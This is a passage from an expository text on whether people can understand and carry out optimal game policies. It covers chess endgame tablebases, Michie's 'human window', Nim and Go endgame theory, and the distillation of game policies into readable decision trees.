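"Fast" in the theorems means fast for a computer, and a rule that is fast in this sense can still be impossible for a person to follow. The argument also has to account for how much a person can remember and calculate. The AI researcher Donald Michie studied this question using chess endgames, and van Emden and Vellino develop his idea as a trade-off between memory and calculation in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*.

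Van Emden and Vellino's smallest case is king and pawn against king, for which M. R. B. Clarke reported a table of 98,304 entries in 1977. Their main case is king and queen against king and rook, which the side with the queen nearly always wins, and they compare four ways to write a program that plays it. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed a table of about 4 million positions for this ending around 1977.

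| Program | Memory | Calculation | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the move in the full table | most | least | no | yes, with the table at hand |
| Search the whole game tree from the rules | least | most | yes | no |
| Match the position to a class, and play that class's move | medium | medium | if the classes make sense to people | yes |
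| Match the position to a subgame with a nearer goal, and search only that | medium | medium | yes | yes |

A table of optimal moves is easy to use, but its entries don't explain the moves. A search program is easy to check because it contains little more than the rules of chess, but a person following it loses track after a few layers of moves and replies. People can both understand and carry out some programs between these extremes. Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning 2*, called this range the *human window*.

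The table is no use to someone without a copy of it. A person who memorised one entry a minute for eight hours a day, and forgot nothing, would need about seven months for the king-and-pawn table and 23 years for the queen-against-rook table. Calculating moves during play doesn't make up for not having the table either. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Lawrence Day and the former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner, played the queen's side against Thompson's table and repeatedly failed to win. They wanted to know the ideas behind the table's defence, but Thompson couldn't explain them and his program gave no explanations, because the table didn't contain any ideas.

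The programs in the middle use ideas such as intermediate goals. A chess expert splits the ending into stages, each aiming for a set of positions from which the rest is easier to win. The search for each stage is shallow, and because a search tree grows exponentially with its depth, several shallow trees are much smaller than one deep one. Van Emden and Vellino say that such a program for queen against rook runs quite quickly on a cheap laptop.

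Van Emden and Vellino also argue that the cheapest program lies somewhere between a pure search and a full table. Adding a little memory to a pure search saves a lot of calculation, and adding a little calculation to a full table saves a lot of memory. Both savings shrink as the programmer goes further. The argument is plausible, but the curves are sketches, not measurements, and they admit that the cheapest real computers can already hold the tables for all the endings in the literature. The cheapest program for a computer may also be too hard for a person to follow, and they report no test in which people played the ending by the staged rules.

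The human window can also be empty. This happens if every program that plays a game perfectly needs either more memory or more calculation than a person has, so that no such program is one people can both understand and carry out. Michie thought that researchers should find out, task by task, whether a window exists, and if so write a program that fits inside it. For chess, van Emden and Vellino use an estimate of 10^50 positions (a 2021 estimate is about 5 × 10^44), so neither a full table nor a full search is possible even for a computer. In some endings, the shortest forced win takes hundreds of moves. No one has proved that the window for perfect chess or Go is empty, but no one has found a program inside it.

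Michie's concern was practical. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of a rolling mill and kept human operators to override it. The operators couldn't make sense of what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working well, and after learning to stand back, they failed to intervene when they needed to. Michie blamed the program, which was written only for performance and had no concepts that the operators could share.

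### How far people look ahead

How much calculation can people do? In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied over 1,000 people and 121 variants of tic-tac-toe with different boards and winning conditions, nearly all of them new to the participants. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and, before playing, estimated the chances of a first-player win and of a draw.

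Of the computer models the researchers compared with people's answers, the best one plays quick imaginary games in which each player looks only one step ahead, prefers moves that help its own goal or block the opponent's, and chooses with some randomness. It accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average estimates, about as much as the noise in the data allows (82%). A model that searches about five moves deep, based on earlier work on experts at a four-in-a-row game, accounted for 65%. A tree search that uses much more computation, of the general kind that Go programs use, accounted for 60%. Playing five to seven imaginary games best matched the spread of people's answers.

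These shallow simulations were somewhat informative. For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result of optimal play, and that result accounted for 62% of the variation in people's estimates. But the games were small and the participants were beginners, so the study provides little evidence about how deep a Go professional can read. A good fit also doesn't prove that people really run six games in their heads.

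Even so, people search far fewer positions than programs do. Collins and colleagues' heavy tree search examined almost 10,000 times as many positions as the model that best fits people. Experts make up part of the difference with memory, as Shin Jin-seo did with the long corner sequence in his match against KataGo.

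## Chess endgames where perfect play is known but not understood

Optimal play in chess is fully known only for positions with few pieces. Computers have worked out the result of every position with up to seven pieces, counting the two kings and leaving aside castling, and anyone can look up the answers online. These endings are the cleanest test of whether people can understand an optimal policy by studying it, because an expert's failure to learn perfect play can't be due to mistakes in the program or a shortage of examples.

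### Building a table backwards from checkmate

Thomas Ströhlein computed the first endgame tables for a doctoral thesis in 1970, and Ken Thompson and others later covered all the endings with four and five pieces. *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) reports Thompson's explanation of his method, in which a program generates every legal position with a given set of pieces and then marks positions in rounds, starting from checkmate.

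The steps below follow the marking for White's king and queen against Black's king. A square's letter gives its column, from a to h, and its number gives its row, counted from White's side.

1. Mark every checkmate with 0. In one of them White's king is on c6, White's queen on b7 and Black's king on b8.
2. Take back one White move from each of these positions and mark the result with 1. The queen could have come from h7, so the position with the queen on h7 and White to move gets a 1. White can mate at once.
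3. Find the positions in which every legal Black move leads to a position that already has a mark, and mark them with 2. If Black's king is on c8, White's king on c6 and the queen on h7, Black can only go to b8 or d8. White then mates with the queen on b7 or d7.
4. Take back a White move again and mark any new position with 3. White's king could have reached c6 from c5, so the position with the king on c5 gets a 3. White mates on the second move.
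5. Carry on until a round adds no new marks.

Apart from stalemates, a position without a mark at the end is one where the defender can always move to another unmarked position, so it is a draw. Each mark D counts the single moves left, White's and Black's together, when the winner hurries and the loser delays:

- D = 1 + the smallest D among the next positions, if the winner is to move;
- D = 1 + the largest D among the next positions, if the loser is to move.

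This method is minimax with a count of moves added. Because the program works backwards, it handles each position a few times at most, however many games pass through it. Captures and promotions lead into other endings, so the tables for those endings must be built first. A separate program can check the finished table by comparing each entry with the entries one move later.

A Bell Labs mainframe took half a day to compute Thompson's table for queen against rook. The longest win takes 31 moves, counted only until White captures the rook because the rest is easy. Mate can take up to 35 moves.

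### What the table stores

The simplest table records only whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw. That isn't enough to play well, since a player could move from one won position to another forever without winning. Most tables therefore add a distance, either to mate or to *conversion*. Conversion means mate, or a capture or promotion that leaves a won ending.

Tables that count moves to conversion and tables that count moves to mate can give different best moves. In one computed win with rook and knight against two knights, White captures a knight on move 243, which is the quickest conversion, and mates on move 246. A check on move 243 would have forced mate one move sooner. Both moves win, so both belong to optimal policies.

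Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who computes very large endgame tables, prefers to count the moves to conversion (a capture or promotion) rather than to mate. He thinks the distance to mate is easy to inflate by putting a few captures or promotions before a long win (ChessBase, 2022). The longest known mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves, and the first six end in a pawn promotion, after which the real difficulty starts.

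Most of the older tables also ignore the fifty-move rule. After tables revealed wins that needed longer, the world chess federation raised the limit to 75 moves for six endings in 1988, then restored the fifty-move limit for all six in 1992. Some of the wins in the tables are therefore draws in a tournament, and newer tables record which ones.

### The longest wins

| Pieces, with kings | Ending | Longest win, in moves to conversion |
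|---|---|---|
| 4 | Queen against rook | 31 |
| 5 | Two knights against pawn | 115 |
| 6 | Rook and knight against two knights | 243 |
| 7 | Queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight | 517 |
| 8 | An ending without pawns | 584 |

Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found the 517-move win in 2006. The longest known win had roughly doubled with each extra piece from five to seven, so people expected more than a thousand moves with eight. Bourzutschky has computed all the eight-piece endings without pawns, and the longest win among them takes 584 moves. In 2025, he and Niklas Fiekas added a table of about 500 trillion eight-piece positions with pawns. These are about 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but by one estimate they cover half of the eight-piece endings that arise in real games. The complete seven-piece set takes up 18.4 terabytes, and a complete eight-piece set would need roughly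 a hundred times as much.

People have looked most closely at the six-piece record. Lewis Stiller found it in 1991, and in 2000 Thompson and Peter Karrer showed that mate takes 262 moves. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) takes its title from the number of positions with rook and knight against two knights and White to move, and reports that White wins 70.08% of them. (Others put the share at 78%.) Only one position, apart from its mirror images, needs 262 moves. If Black's king starts one square to the left, the win takes 121 moves, and if it starts on any of three other neighbouring squares, the game is a draw.

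White's first move in this position is a quiet king move, with no piece under attack, and it is the only move that wins. White has only one winning move on eleven of the first fourteen turns and on every turn from 125 to 134. In between, White seems to make no progress for dozens of moves. White's pieces hem in the knights and then let them go for another thirty or forty moves.

The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé played through these moves and compared the experience to "being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian." He judged that a grandmaster understands them no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

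Krabbé was giving his impression and didn't test any grandmasters. Friedel came closer to a test when he visited Garry Kasparov, then world champion, at a training camp with four leading analysts. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, a later and longer version of Friedel's article, he showed them two positions from the middle of a win of some 200 moves. White needed eight accurate moves to get from one to the other, and any mistake would have led to a draw. Friedel asked only which position came first. After a few minutes the whole team laughed and said the task was impossible, because the two positions looked exactly equivalent to them.

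Some of the best players in the world couldn't see progress in this ending. They had only a few minutes and a single pair of positions, so this doesn't show that they couldn't have learned. But someone who can't tell which of two positions is nearer to the win can't use intermediate goals to get there.

### Queen against rook

Endgames with four pieces are much closer to what people can manage. Before the tables existed, strong players considered winning with queen against rook routine. Ludek Pachman, a grandmaster and endgame expert, wrote in 1977 that it was simple enough for anyone who knew the correct method. In a 1983 match, Viktor Korchnoi made the 20-year-old Kasparov prove he could do it, and resigned ten moves after Kasparov got his queen.

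Thompson's table defended much better than Korchnoi. Lawrence Day and Hans Berliner failed to beat it in Toronto, and later in the 1970s Thompson challenged Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion. *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992) reconstructs both of Browne's games. Browne started 31 moves from the win, the maximum, and had two hours and fifty moves to win. He stopped on move 45, when he still needed nine more. After a week of intensive preparation, he tried again from the same position, rotated on the board, and won on the fiftieth move.

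The table makes it possible to measure every mistake as the number of moves it adds to the win. Against a perfect defender, the length of a won game is the starting distance plus all the moves lost on the way:

- In the first game Browne made 12 mistakes and lost 23 moves, so he needed 31 + 23 = 54.
- In the second he made 12 mistakes and lost 19 moves, so he needed 31 + 19 = 50.

Jansen doubts that Browne learned much in the week between the two games. The games were similar for the first thirty moves, and near the end of the second Browne was perhaps lucky to reach a repeating pattern that led straight to the win.

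Artur Yusupov, one of the best players in the world at the time, also failed to win one of the long positions within fifty moves, after a spectator recruited him to help win a ten-dollar bet with Friedel. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov made a hurried attempt together at Friedel's computer in a tournament press room and didn't win either.

Jansen examined 24 games between masters or grandmasters that reached the ending of queen against rook, and the queen won every time. But the players with the queen made 79 mistakes in 245 moves and lost an average of 0.72 moves for each move they played, while the players with the rook lost 0.83. These losses roughly cancelled, so the games lasted about as long as they would have with perfect play, which is why everyone had thought the ending was easy. Against a perfect defender, a player who loses 0.72 moves per move gains only 0.28, and can win within fifty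 moves only from positions up to 14 moves deep. Half of the non-trivial positions are at least 19 moves deep.

The masters did worst between about 7 and 15 moves from the win, where they lost roughly one move for every move they played and so made no progress. Closer in, they could calculate the win. Further out, general advice such as keeping the king away from the edge worked fairly well, and more than one move was often optimal. In between, the win was too far away to calculate and the advice stopped working. Checks, which players like because they limit the replies, tend to be the best moves within 10 moves of the win or more than 28 moves away. Between those distances, they beat random moves in fewer than half of the positions. The sample of the masters' moves is small, with 245 moves spread over some thirty distances, but Browne made most of his mistakes in a similar region, between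 14 and 20 moves from the win. The endgame books that Jansen checked were also mostly right about short wins and flawed on longer ones.

Jansen also found that some patterns in the table have a short explanation. For instance, White has trouble avoiding checks from the rook when the queen is on one particular square. Many other patterns seemed impossible to explain without showing a large part of the search tree.

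A theoretically optimal defence can be easier for a person to beat than another defence. Thompson's program treated all drawing moves as equal, so in a drawn position it would sometimes give up its extra material for nothing. Jansen wrote programs that defended with the rook using both the endgame table and a model of human errors. His human subjects made larger errors against these programs than against the table alone.

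Still, at least one person learned to beat the table. At 14, Peter Leko stayed at Friedel's house and said that of course he could win with a queen against a rook, but he failed against the computer. That night he worked out a winning strategy in his head, in the dark, and the next morning he proved it with flawless play. Friedel doesn't say how many games Leko played or how deep the starting positions were, and Leko later played a match for the world championship, so an average master might not be able to do the same. But his success does show that the table's moves in this ending are not beyond human reach. It came after an evening of practice against a perfect defender, which a book can't provide.

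### Two bishops against a knight

In 1983 Thompson asked John Roycroft, the editor of the endgame magazine EG, which five-piece ending to compute next. Roycroft was sure it should be two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published a position in which the side with the knight sets up a *fortress* in a corner, a defence that the attacker supposedly can't break, and every authority since had agreed that the position was a draw. Roycroft had shown in 1972 that the bishops can force the defender out of the corner, but he couldn't tell whether the defender could then rebuild the fortress in another corner.

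EG's *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983) reports that the bishops win from the fortress and from almost every other position, and that the win can take 66 moves. Expert opinion on this five-piece ending had been wrong for 132 years.

Roycroft went through ten lines of perfect play from the longest win. The program had printed, beside each move, every other move that was equally good. He made out five phases:

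1. White's king takes 11 or 12 moves to free the two bishops, which start shut in near a corner.
2. Black spends 14 or 15 moves running to the fortress, in whichever corner is available.
3. White forces Black out with a manoeuvre like the one Roycroft had published.
4. For some 23 moves Black tries to get free and often seems about to succeed, but ends up at the edge with the knight beside the king.
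5. White wins the knight in about 12 more moves.

A player can learn the first three phases and the last one as goals, but not the fourth. Roycroft wrote that its moves are "not to be found in any book" and are at times marked by "excruciating slowness and mystery". He could say where the phase begins and where it has to end, which Kasparov's team could not do for rook and knight against two knights, but he did not understand the reasons for the moves in between. Van Emden and Vellino's staged program for queen against rook depends on goals near enough for a shallow search to reach, and 23 moves is too far for that.

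Nine years later, at the Linares tournament of 1992, the grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game (stopped play to finish it later) in a position that could lead to two bishops against a knight. Timman prepared from published articles on the computer's analysis and then won the ending. *A Database as a Second* (a second is a player's assistant) analyses the game and remarks that tables had hardly affected grandmaster play until then. Timman had time to prepare a specific position, and his human opponent could also make mistakes. His win shows that a person can learn something useful from the table in a short time, but it is only weak evidence that he could have beaten the table itself.

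John Nunn, an English grandmaster and mathematician, did the same work on a larger scale. In the 1990s he published three books based on detailed analysis of the tables, covering rook endings, endings without pawns, and endings with bishops and knights. Writing such a book means choosing which of millions of positions a player should study and finding the plan that connects them, if there is one.

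### What separates the endings people mastered

A 31-move win is easier to learn than a 243-move one, but people also learn long wins in other parts of chess, so it matters how much a player can get wrong along the way. With a queen against a rook, White usually has 15 to 20 moves that keep the win, only one of which is the fastest. Six to eight moves typically throw the win away, mostly through blunders that masters spot at once. No player in Jansen's 24 games made such a blunder with the queen. Smaller mistakes only delay the win, and the fifty-move rule limits the total delay to 50 − D moves from a position D moves deep. The limit is 19 from the hardest position, and Browne used all 19 in his second game.

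A player can therefore win this ending without finding the tablebase's moves. A policy that takes 45 moves to win a position that could be won in 31 is still optimal, because the result is the same. Leko, and anyone else who learns to win reliably within the move limit, plays optimally in that sense, using a policy that one person can remember.

The six-piece record leaves much less room for error. On most of the first fourteen moves, only one move wins for White and every other legal move draws, so a merely sensible plan fails within a few moves. A person would have to find the winning moves by calculation, which is not feasible at this depth, or by a rule that always picks the right move, and nobody has found such a rule. Some wins in this ending are less strict than the longest one, but Kasparov's team still had no way to see progress in it. In queen against rook, by contrast, a player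 can see Black's king being driven to the edge, and in two bishops against a knight, Roycroft could name four of the five phases.

Players have also studied some of these endings more than others, which complicates the comparison. Queen against rook turns up regularly, often after a pawn promotes, so players have a reason to study it, and André Chéron's endgame manual has seven pages on it. Timman studied two bishops against a knight because he had a game to win. Rook and knight against two knights had never occurred in a recorded game when Krabbé wrote about it, and the fifty-move rule would turn its longest wins into draws anyway, so nobody has had much reason to spend years on it. According to the 2002 ChessBase article, a few decades of intense work might be enough to understand the ending, but it is more likely that no one ever will.

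## Superhuman policies that people can read and apply

Leko could beat a perfect defender with a policy he kept in his head. People have also written down such policies for a few games and for parts of others. Sometimes they gave up nothing to do so, but usually they had to limit the positions the policy covers or accept slower or weaker play.

### Nim

In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from a single pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. For a game that starts with piles of 3, 4 and 5, a table of perfect play needs 120 entries. A player can replace the table with one rule, which is to write the pile sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column.

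| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

When piles of 3, 4 and 5 are written in binary, only the twos column has an odd number of ones, so their binary sum is 2. A winning move has to change only that column. Doing this to the pile of 4 or 5 would mean adding counters, so the only winning move is to take two from the pile of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5.

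The proof is short. A move changes exactly one pile, so if every column is even, any move makes at least one column odd. If some columns are odd, the player can choose a pile with a one in the leftmost odd column and flip that pile's digits in all the odd columns, which makes every column even. The move is legal because the leftmost changed digit goes from one to zero, so the pile shrinks. The empty table has only even columns, so a player who always leaves even columns takes the last counter. For example, if the opponent faces 1, 4 and 5 and removes the five, the winning reply is to cut the four down to one.

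Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy showed independently in the 1930s that this rule extends to every game that must end, in which both players have the same moves available and the last player able to move wins. Each position in these games is equivalent to a single Nim pile, and a player who faces several games at once can add the pile sizes in binary without carrying. Finding the size of the equivalent pile may still take a long calculation. The theorem does not cover chess or Go because each side plays only its own pieces.

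### Late endings in Go

Near the end of a game of Go, safe stones often keep the remaining fights separate, like the piles in Nim. In *Mathematical Go* (1994), Wolfe and Berlekamp used the mathematics of independent games to analyse such endings. According to their publisher, they solved problems from real games that had stumped professionals.

A single number describes a Nim pile, but a Go area needs a small tree of local moves and scores. Suppose Black can play a corner move that threatens to gain 9 points but gains only 1 if White answers. If White moves there first, Black gets nothing. On the side, Black gets 2 points by moving first and nothing otherwise. If Black takes the side at once, White plays in the corner and Black has 2 points. If Black starts in the corner, White has to answer, and Black then takes the side and has 3.

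Any strong player would find that order, but with a dozen areas and more complicated threats, even professionals can fail to find the right one. *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames* (Müller and Gasser, 1996) describes a program that computes it. The program splits the board into independent areas and builds the tree for each one. These trees include several moves in a row by the same player, since the opponent may be playing elsewhere. The program then adds the trees by the rules of the theory and chooses a move that preserves the value of their sum.

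The sum can be unwieldy, running to several hundred characters in an example with seven areas. Before adding the trees, the program simplifies them by *chilling*, which deducts one point from a player for each move they make. An area worth 1 to Black if Black moves first and 0 if White moves first becomes the number ½. Different endings stay different after chilling, so the program loses no information.

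People can also use the theory by hand. Berlekamp and Kim (1996), in *Where Is the "Thousand-Dollar Ko"?*, composed a full-board ending with 22 regions. They found each region's chilled value, mostly by looking it up in the book, and ranked the regions by how much a move there gains. Both players should make most of the important moves in a single order. The remaining choices were when to play in one region and how to handle a ko, which left five lines of play to compare. They concluded that White wins by one point, but that Black wins by one point if two stones are added to the board.

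The correct play is hard to find by instinct. White has enough threats elsewhere to win the only ko visible at the start, but must let Black fill it. That ko stumped every contestant in a competition sponsored by Ishi Press. The ko that decides the game is somewhere else and begins to affect play soon after move 20.

Berlekamp and Kim designed this position to show what the theory can do, so it doesn't show how often a professional would need the theory. Even here, some neighbouring regions weren't completely independent because they shared stones that weren't fully safe. Berlekamp and Kim had to check that each of these connections left the main order of play unchanged.

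The method doesn't work earlier in a game because the areas are too large and few stones are safe, so a move in one area affects others. Müller and Gasser estimate that an area of n points has about 2ⁿ × n! sequences of moves, which is 3.7 billion for ten points. Recognising repeated positions reduces this to at most 3ⁿ arrangements, which is 59,049 for ten points but still about 200 trillion for thirty. Kos also create loops, which the classical theory can't handle. The program deals with some kos by computing the value twice, once as if Black won every ko and once as if White did. If the two values agree, the ko doesn't affect the value.

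Go endings can be hard to solve even when their areas are independent. In *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard*, Wolfe (2002) proved that solving endings on arbitrarily large boards is at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory, even if each area has a small game tree and live stones separate it from the rest. The theory gives a usable policy when most of the areas can be ranked, as in Berlekamp and Kim's problem.

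### Rules learned from endgame tables

Chess endings rarely split into independent parts, so researchers tried to use computers to extract readable rules from endgame tables. In the late 1970s, Ross Quinlan wrote ID3, a program that learns *decision trees*, which are series of questions where each answer leads to another question or a verdict. Shapiro's *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983) gives the example of a tree for deciding whether to use an umbrella, where the verdict is yes only if the weather is wet, you have no shelter and you aren't already soaked.

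ID3 needs a list of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions about a position and a set of positions with known results.

1. It starts with a small random sample of positions.
2. It builds a tree that classifies the sample correctly, choosing questions that separate the results well.
3. It tests the tree on all the other positions and adds some of the mistakes to the sample.
4. It repeats the last two steps until there are no mistakes.

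If every question has the same answer for two positions with different results, no tree built from those questions can separate them, and a person has to add a question that does. If there are no such pairs, the finished tree is correct for every position in the table.

Michie compared such a tree with search and a look-up table on one difficult chess classification.

| Method | Time per position (milliseconds) | Memory (thousands of words) |
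|---|---|---|
| Search | 7.67 | 2.1 |
| Look-up table | 1.12 | 67.7 |
| Tree made by ID3 | 0.96 | 2.5 |

The tree was the fastest and needed little more memory than the search. This comparison measured the trade-off between memory and calculation that van Emden and Vellino could only sketch. Quinlan's best hand-written program was about 30% less efficient than the tree, and on a harder problem the gap grew to 400%.

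But the tree was hard to read. Shapiro reports that earlier work of this kind produced "machine-oriented rules opaque to the user". ID3 chooses each question by how well it separates the examples, so the questions along one branch can involve unrelated ideas. Shapiro wanted "brain-compatible" rules, which a person could understand and check mentally on any position.

His method, *structured induction*, keeps the learning program but first has a chess expert divide the problem into the ideas that matter and split those into simpler ones. For each idea, the expert supplies examples, looks at the small tree that ID3 builds, and adds examples where the tree is wrong. The tree above then uses the outputs of the small trees as its tests. Shapiro argued that experts are much better at supplying examples than at stating their rules, because they have largely forgotten how they learned their skill.

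He tried this on two endings. In one, White has a king and pawn against a king, with Black to move. In the other, White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, against a king and rook, with White to move.

| | King and pawn against king | Pawn on a7 against rook |
|---|---|---|
| Legal positions | 83,622 | 209,718 |
| Distinct sets of answers to the questions | 2,412 | 3,196 |
| Examples ID3 needed without structure | 304 | 175 |
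| Trees in the structured solution | 6 | 9 |

For the harder ending, 175 examples were enough to produce a single tree that is correct for all 209,718 positions. This works only because the questions already contain a lot of chess knowledge. The structured solution's nine trees are also completely correct, and they concern ideas a player would recognise, such as a threatened mate, a double attack, or a check that drives the king away and exposes the pawn behind it. Shapiro started without a table for this ending. His examples came from human experts, including the former Scottish champion Danny Kopec, and he later used a table to check the result.

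The chess masters he consulted had thought that no person could write a complete set of rules for this ending. Structured induction produced one, along with a program that explains each verdict in words. But a person had to invent the structure, and the trees show only whether White wins, not how far away the win is, so a player who follows them may still need another way to make progress.

### Rules that improve the reader

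A rule can look readable without helping anyone. In 1988 Michie proposed a test for this, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises. A *weak* learner improves at its task with more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An *ultra-strong* learner teaches people to perform better than they would by studying the data alone. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) classes AlphaGo as weak. Shapiro's trees are at least strong, but only an experiment with players could show whether they are ultra-strong.

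In 2018, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues found that people couldn't reliably work out a concept from examples, but could apply a definition that a program had learned from those examples. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai et al., 2020) extended the test to simple two-player games. People who received machine-learned rules that fitted a "cognitive window", a limit on what a person can take in and carry out, did significantly better than people who taught themselves. When the rules fell outside the window, people did significantly worse than those who had no help. A correct rule can therefore make people play worse, which is a reason to test it on people before calling it an explanation.

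Michie also wanted to teach experts things that no expert knew. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that Roycroft studied two bishops against a knight and showed partial mastery in a later test, but couldn't master the whole ending. They moved on to two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions, and asked thirteen grandmasters to divide one of its longest wins into phases. Three replied, and all asked that their comments stay private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the other ten were awed by the difficulty, though they may have had other reasons, such as being busy. Their colleague Muggleton was meanwhile writing programs that invent intermediate concepts, to replace the expert's part in Shapiro's method.

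### From trained networks to trees

Most tasks have no complete table to learn from, but a trained network can supply an action for any state. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, uses such a network to train a decision tree. It first fits a tree to the network's actions. Then it repeatedly lets the tree act, records the states that come up, adds the network's action for each to the training data and fits a new tree. The repetition is important because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network would never reach by itself.

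VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong choice is costly. The weight of a state s is

ℓ(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of the state and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and continuing well. In the tic-tac-toe position analysed earlier, X's best move is worth +1 and the others −1, so the weight is 2. On the empty board every move leads to a draw, so the weight is 0 and the tree needn't copy the network's favourite opening.

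This weighting addresses a weakness of fidelity as a measure. In queen against rook, a policy could disagree with the table on every move and still win, whereas in rook and knight against two knights one wrong move often gives a draw. If a simplified policy matches its teacher 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of matching the teacher for 100 moves in a row. The effect of a mismatch depends entirely on which move it affects, so fidelity is informative only alongside results.

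*SPOT* (2025) credits VIPER with producing smaller and more accurate trees than plain imitation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that VIPER's decision trees can match the original network's performance, and that researchers can check them for stability and correctness. The survey also describes a successor, MoËT, which does better on both fidelity and reward but combines several trees, so there is more to read. According to *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), VIPER works only when a few numbers describe the state, and scales poorly to richer settings. A full Go board is a much richer setting.

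Part of the difficulty is the vocabulary, since a tree that tests the brightness of single pixels is no easier to understand than a network. One method in the survey first extracts the objects on the screen and their coordinates, so that each test is about an object. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which turns trained agents into logical rules, isolates the effect of vocabulary in a small puzzle with a door and a key. It fits the same kinds of tree twice, once to absolute coordinates and once to positions relative to the agent. It also compares its rules with a tree of the same size, so that a tree can't do better just by being larger.

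Another approach, which *SPOT* favours, is to optimise a small tree directly for the reward it earns instead of training it to copy a large teacher network. A small tree can't copy everything the network does, and the best small tree may play quite differently.

In full chess, readable rules learned by machine are still weak. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) turned seven patterns from an older program, which learns logical rules from examples, into rules that suggest moves. Krishnan and Martens tested the rules on 325,830 positions from 5,000 online games. Their measure of playing strength, *divergence*, adds up how much worse a rule's suggested moves are than an engine's best moves, counting at most three suggestions and giving the later ones less weight. They used two engines, the strong program Stockfish 14 and a version of Maia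 that imitates human players at roughly beginner level.

| Rule | Share of positions where it applies | Divergence from Stockfish | Divergence from Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 96% | 379 | 9.2 |
| Discovered threat | 96% | 376 | 1.2 |
| Pin | 79% | 526 | 4.9 |
| Check | 45% | 549 | 4.0 |
| Fork | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
| Skewer | 22% | 748 | 5.4 |
| Discovered check | about 0% | 339 | 18.6 |
| Random legal move | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

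Stockfish rates all seven rules worse than random moves, but five of them are closer to Maia's choices than random moves are. The comparison with random moves is a little unfair, because each rule's average covers only the positions where it applies, and a bad move is likely to do a lot of damage in a position that allows a fork. Still, the fork rule requires only that a piece can attack the king and another piece at once. It applies even when the opponent can simply capture the forking piece, which a good player would notice and a beginner might not.

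*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026), a related paper, learns its rules from game records. These rules also approximate a beginner better than a random baseline does. They are readable but far from superhuman.

### Good enough instead of best

Readable policies have worked best when their makers gave up something that didn't affect the result, such as solving a Rubik's Cube in the fewest turns. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. Researchers proved in 2010 that 20 turns are enough to solve any of them, and some need all 20. No person can find the shortest solutions by following a rule, but millions of people can solve the cube with longer ones.

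| Method | What the solver memorises | Typical number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest solution | more than any person could | at most 20 |
| CFOP, popular with speedcubers | 78 sequences for the last layer | 55 to 60 |
| Beginner's layer method | fewer than ten sequences | often over 100 |

Both human methods solve the cube in stages. Each sequence puts some pieces in place and restores the pieces that were already correct, so the solver can always see progress and never needs to plan the whole solution. These methods take three or more times as many turns, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to solve the cube.

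A slow win counts as much as a fast one unless a move limit intervenes. Niblett (1982), in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, calls a strategy "correct" if it always achieves at least the value of the starting position, however long that takes. He wrote a strategy for king and pawn against king, built from a hierarchy of ideas that chess players use, and proved it correct. Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, later automated part of this work. Their program uses the distances in an endgame table to divide an ending into stages, and learns a separate way of scoring positions for each stage. The aim is to reach each goal reliably, "but not necessarily as quickly as possible".

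Giving up speed doesn't help when the result itself depends on exact moves. Niblett also studied how to defend with a knight against a rook. Ivan Bratko had written advice for this defence as a list of goals for a program to pursue by shallow search. Niblett computed the full endgame table and found errors in the advice, and then in Bratko's corrected version. Defending correctly proved hard even for masters. Niblett concluded that further repairs would make the advice hard to modify and "conceptually opaque", which defeats the purpose of readable advice.

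A policy can also be made smaller by leaving out positions that its own moves avoid. Random Chaos' *Connect 4 Weakly Solved in 150KB With Zero Runtime Search* describes WeakC4, a policy for Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. A table of every position takes 14 terabytes. WeakC4 guarantees a win for the first player with about 150 kilobytes and no search, because it covers only the positions that can arise when the first player follows it. According to daily.dev, it uses a small tree of opening moves to reach positions where the player can finish the game by following a readable diagram, and it comes with flash cards for memorising the opening. If a person can learn the cards and apply the diagrams without error, they can play the first player's side perfectly from memory, in a game much harder than tic-tac-toe.

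Go offers less room for this kind of saving because, although only the result matters, an inefficient move usually gives the opponent points, and against a strong opponent a few lost points decide the game. KataGo is superhuman without being perfect, and a readable policy for the whole game could be too, but nobody has written one. The best unaided humans are much weaker than KataGo, and experts can't write down everything they know as rules.

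## What researchers can read inside chess and Go networks

Researchers can record every number a network computes, change any of them, and run the network again on as many positions as they like. They can't examine an expert's brain this way to find the rules the expert can't write down. The hard part is relating the network's numbers to chess or Go.

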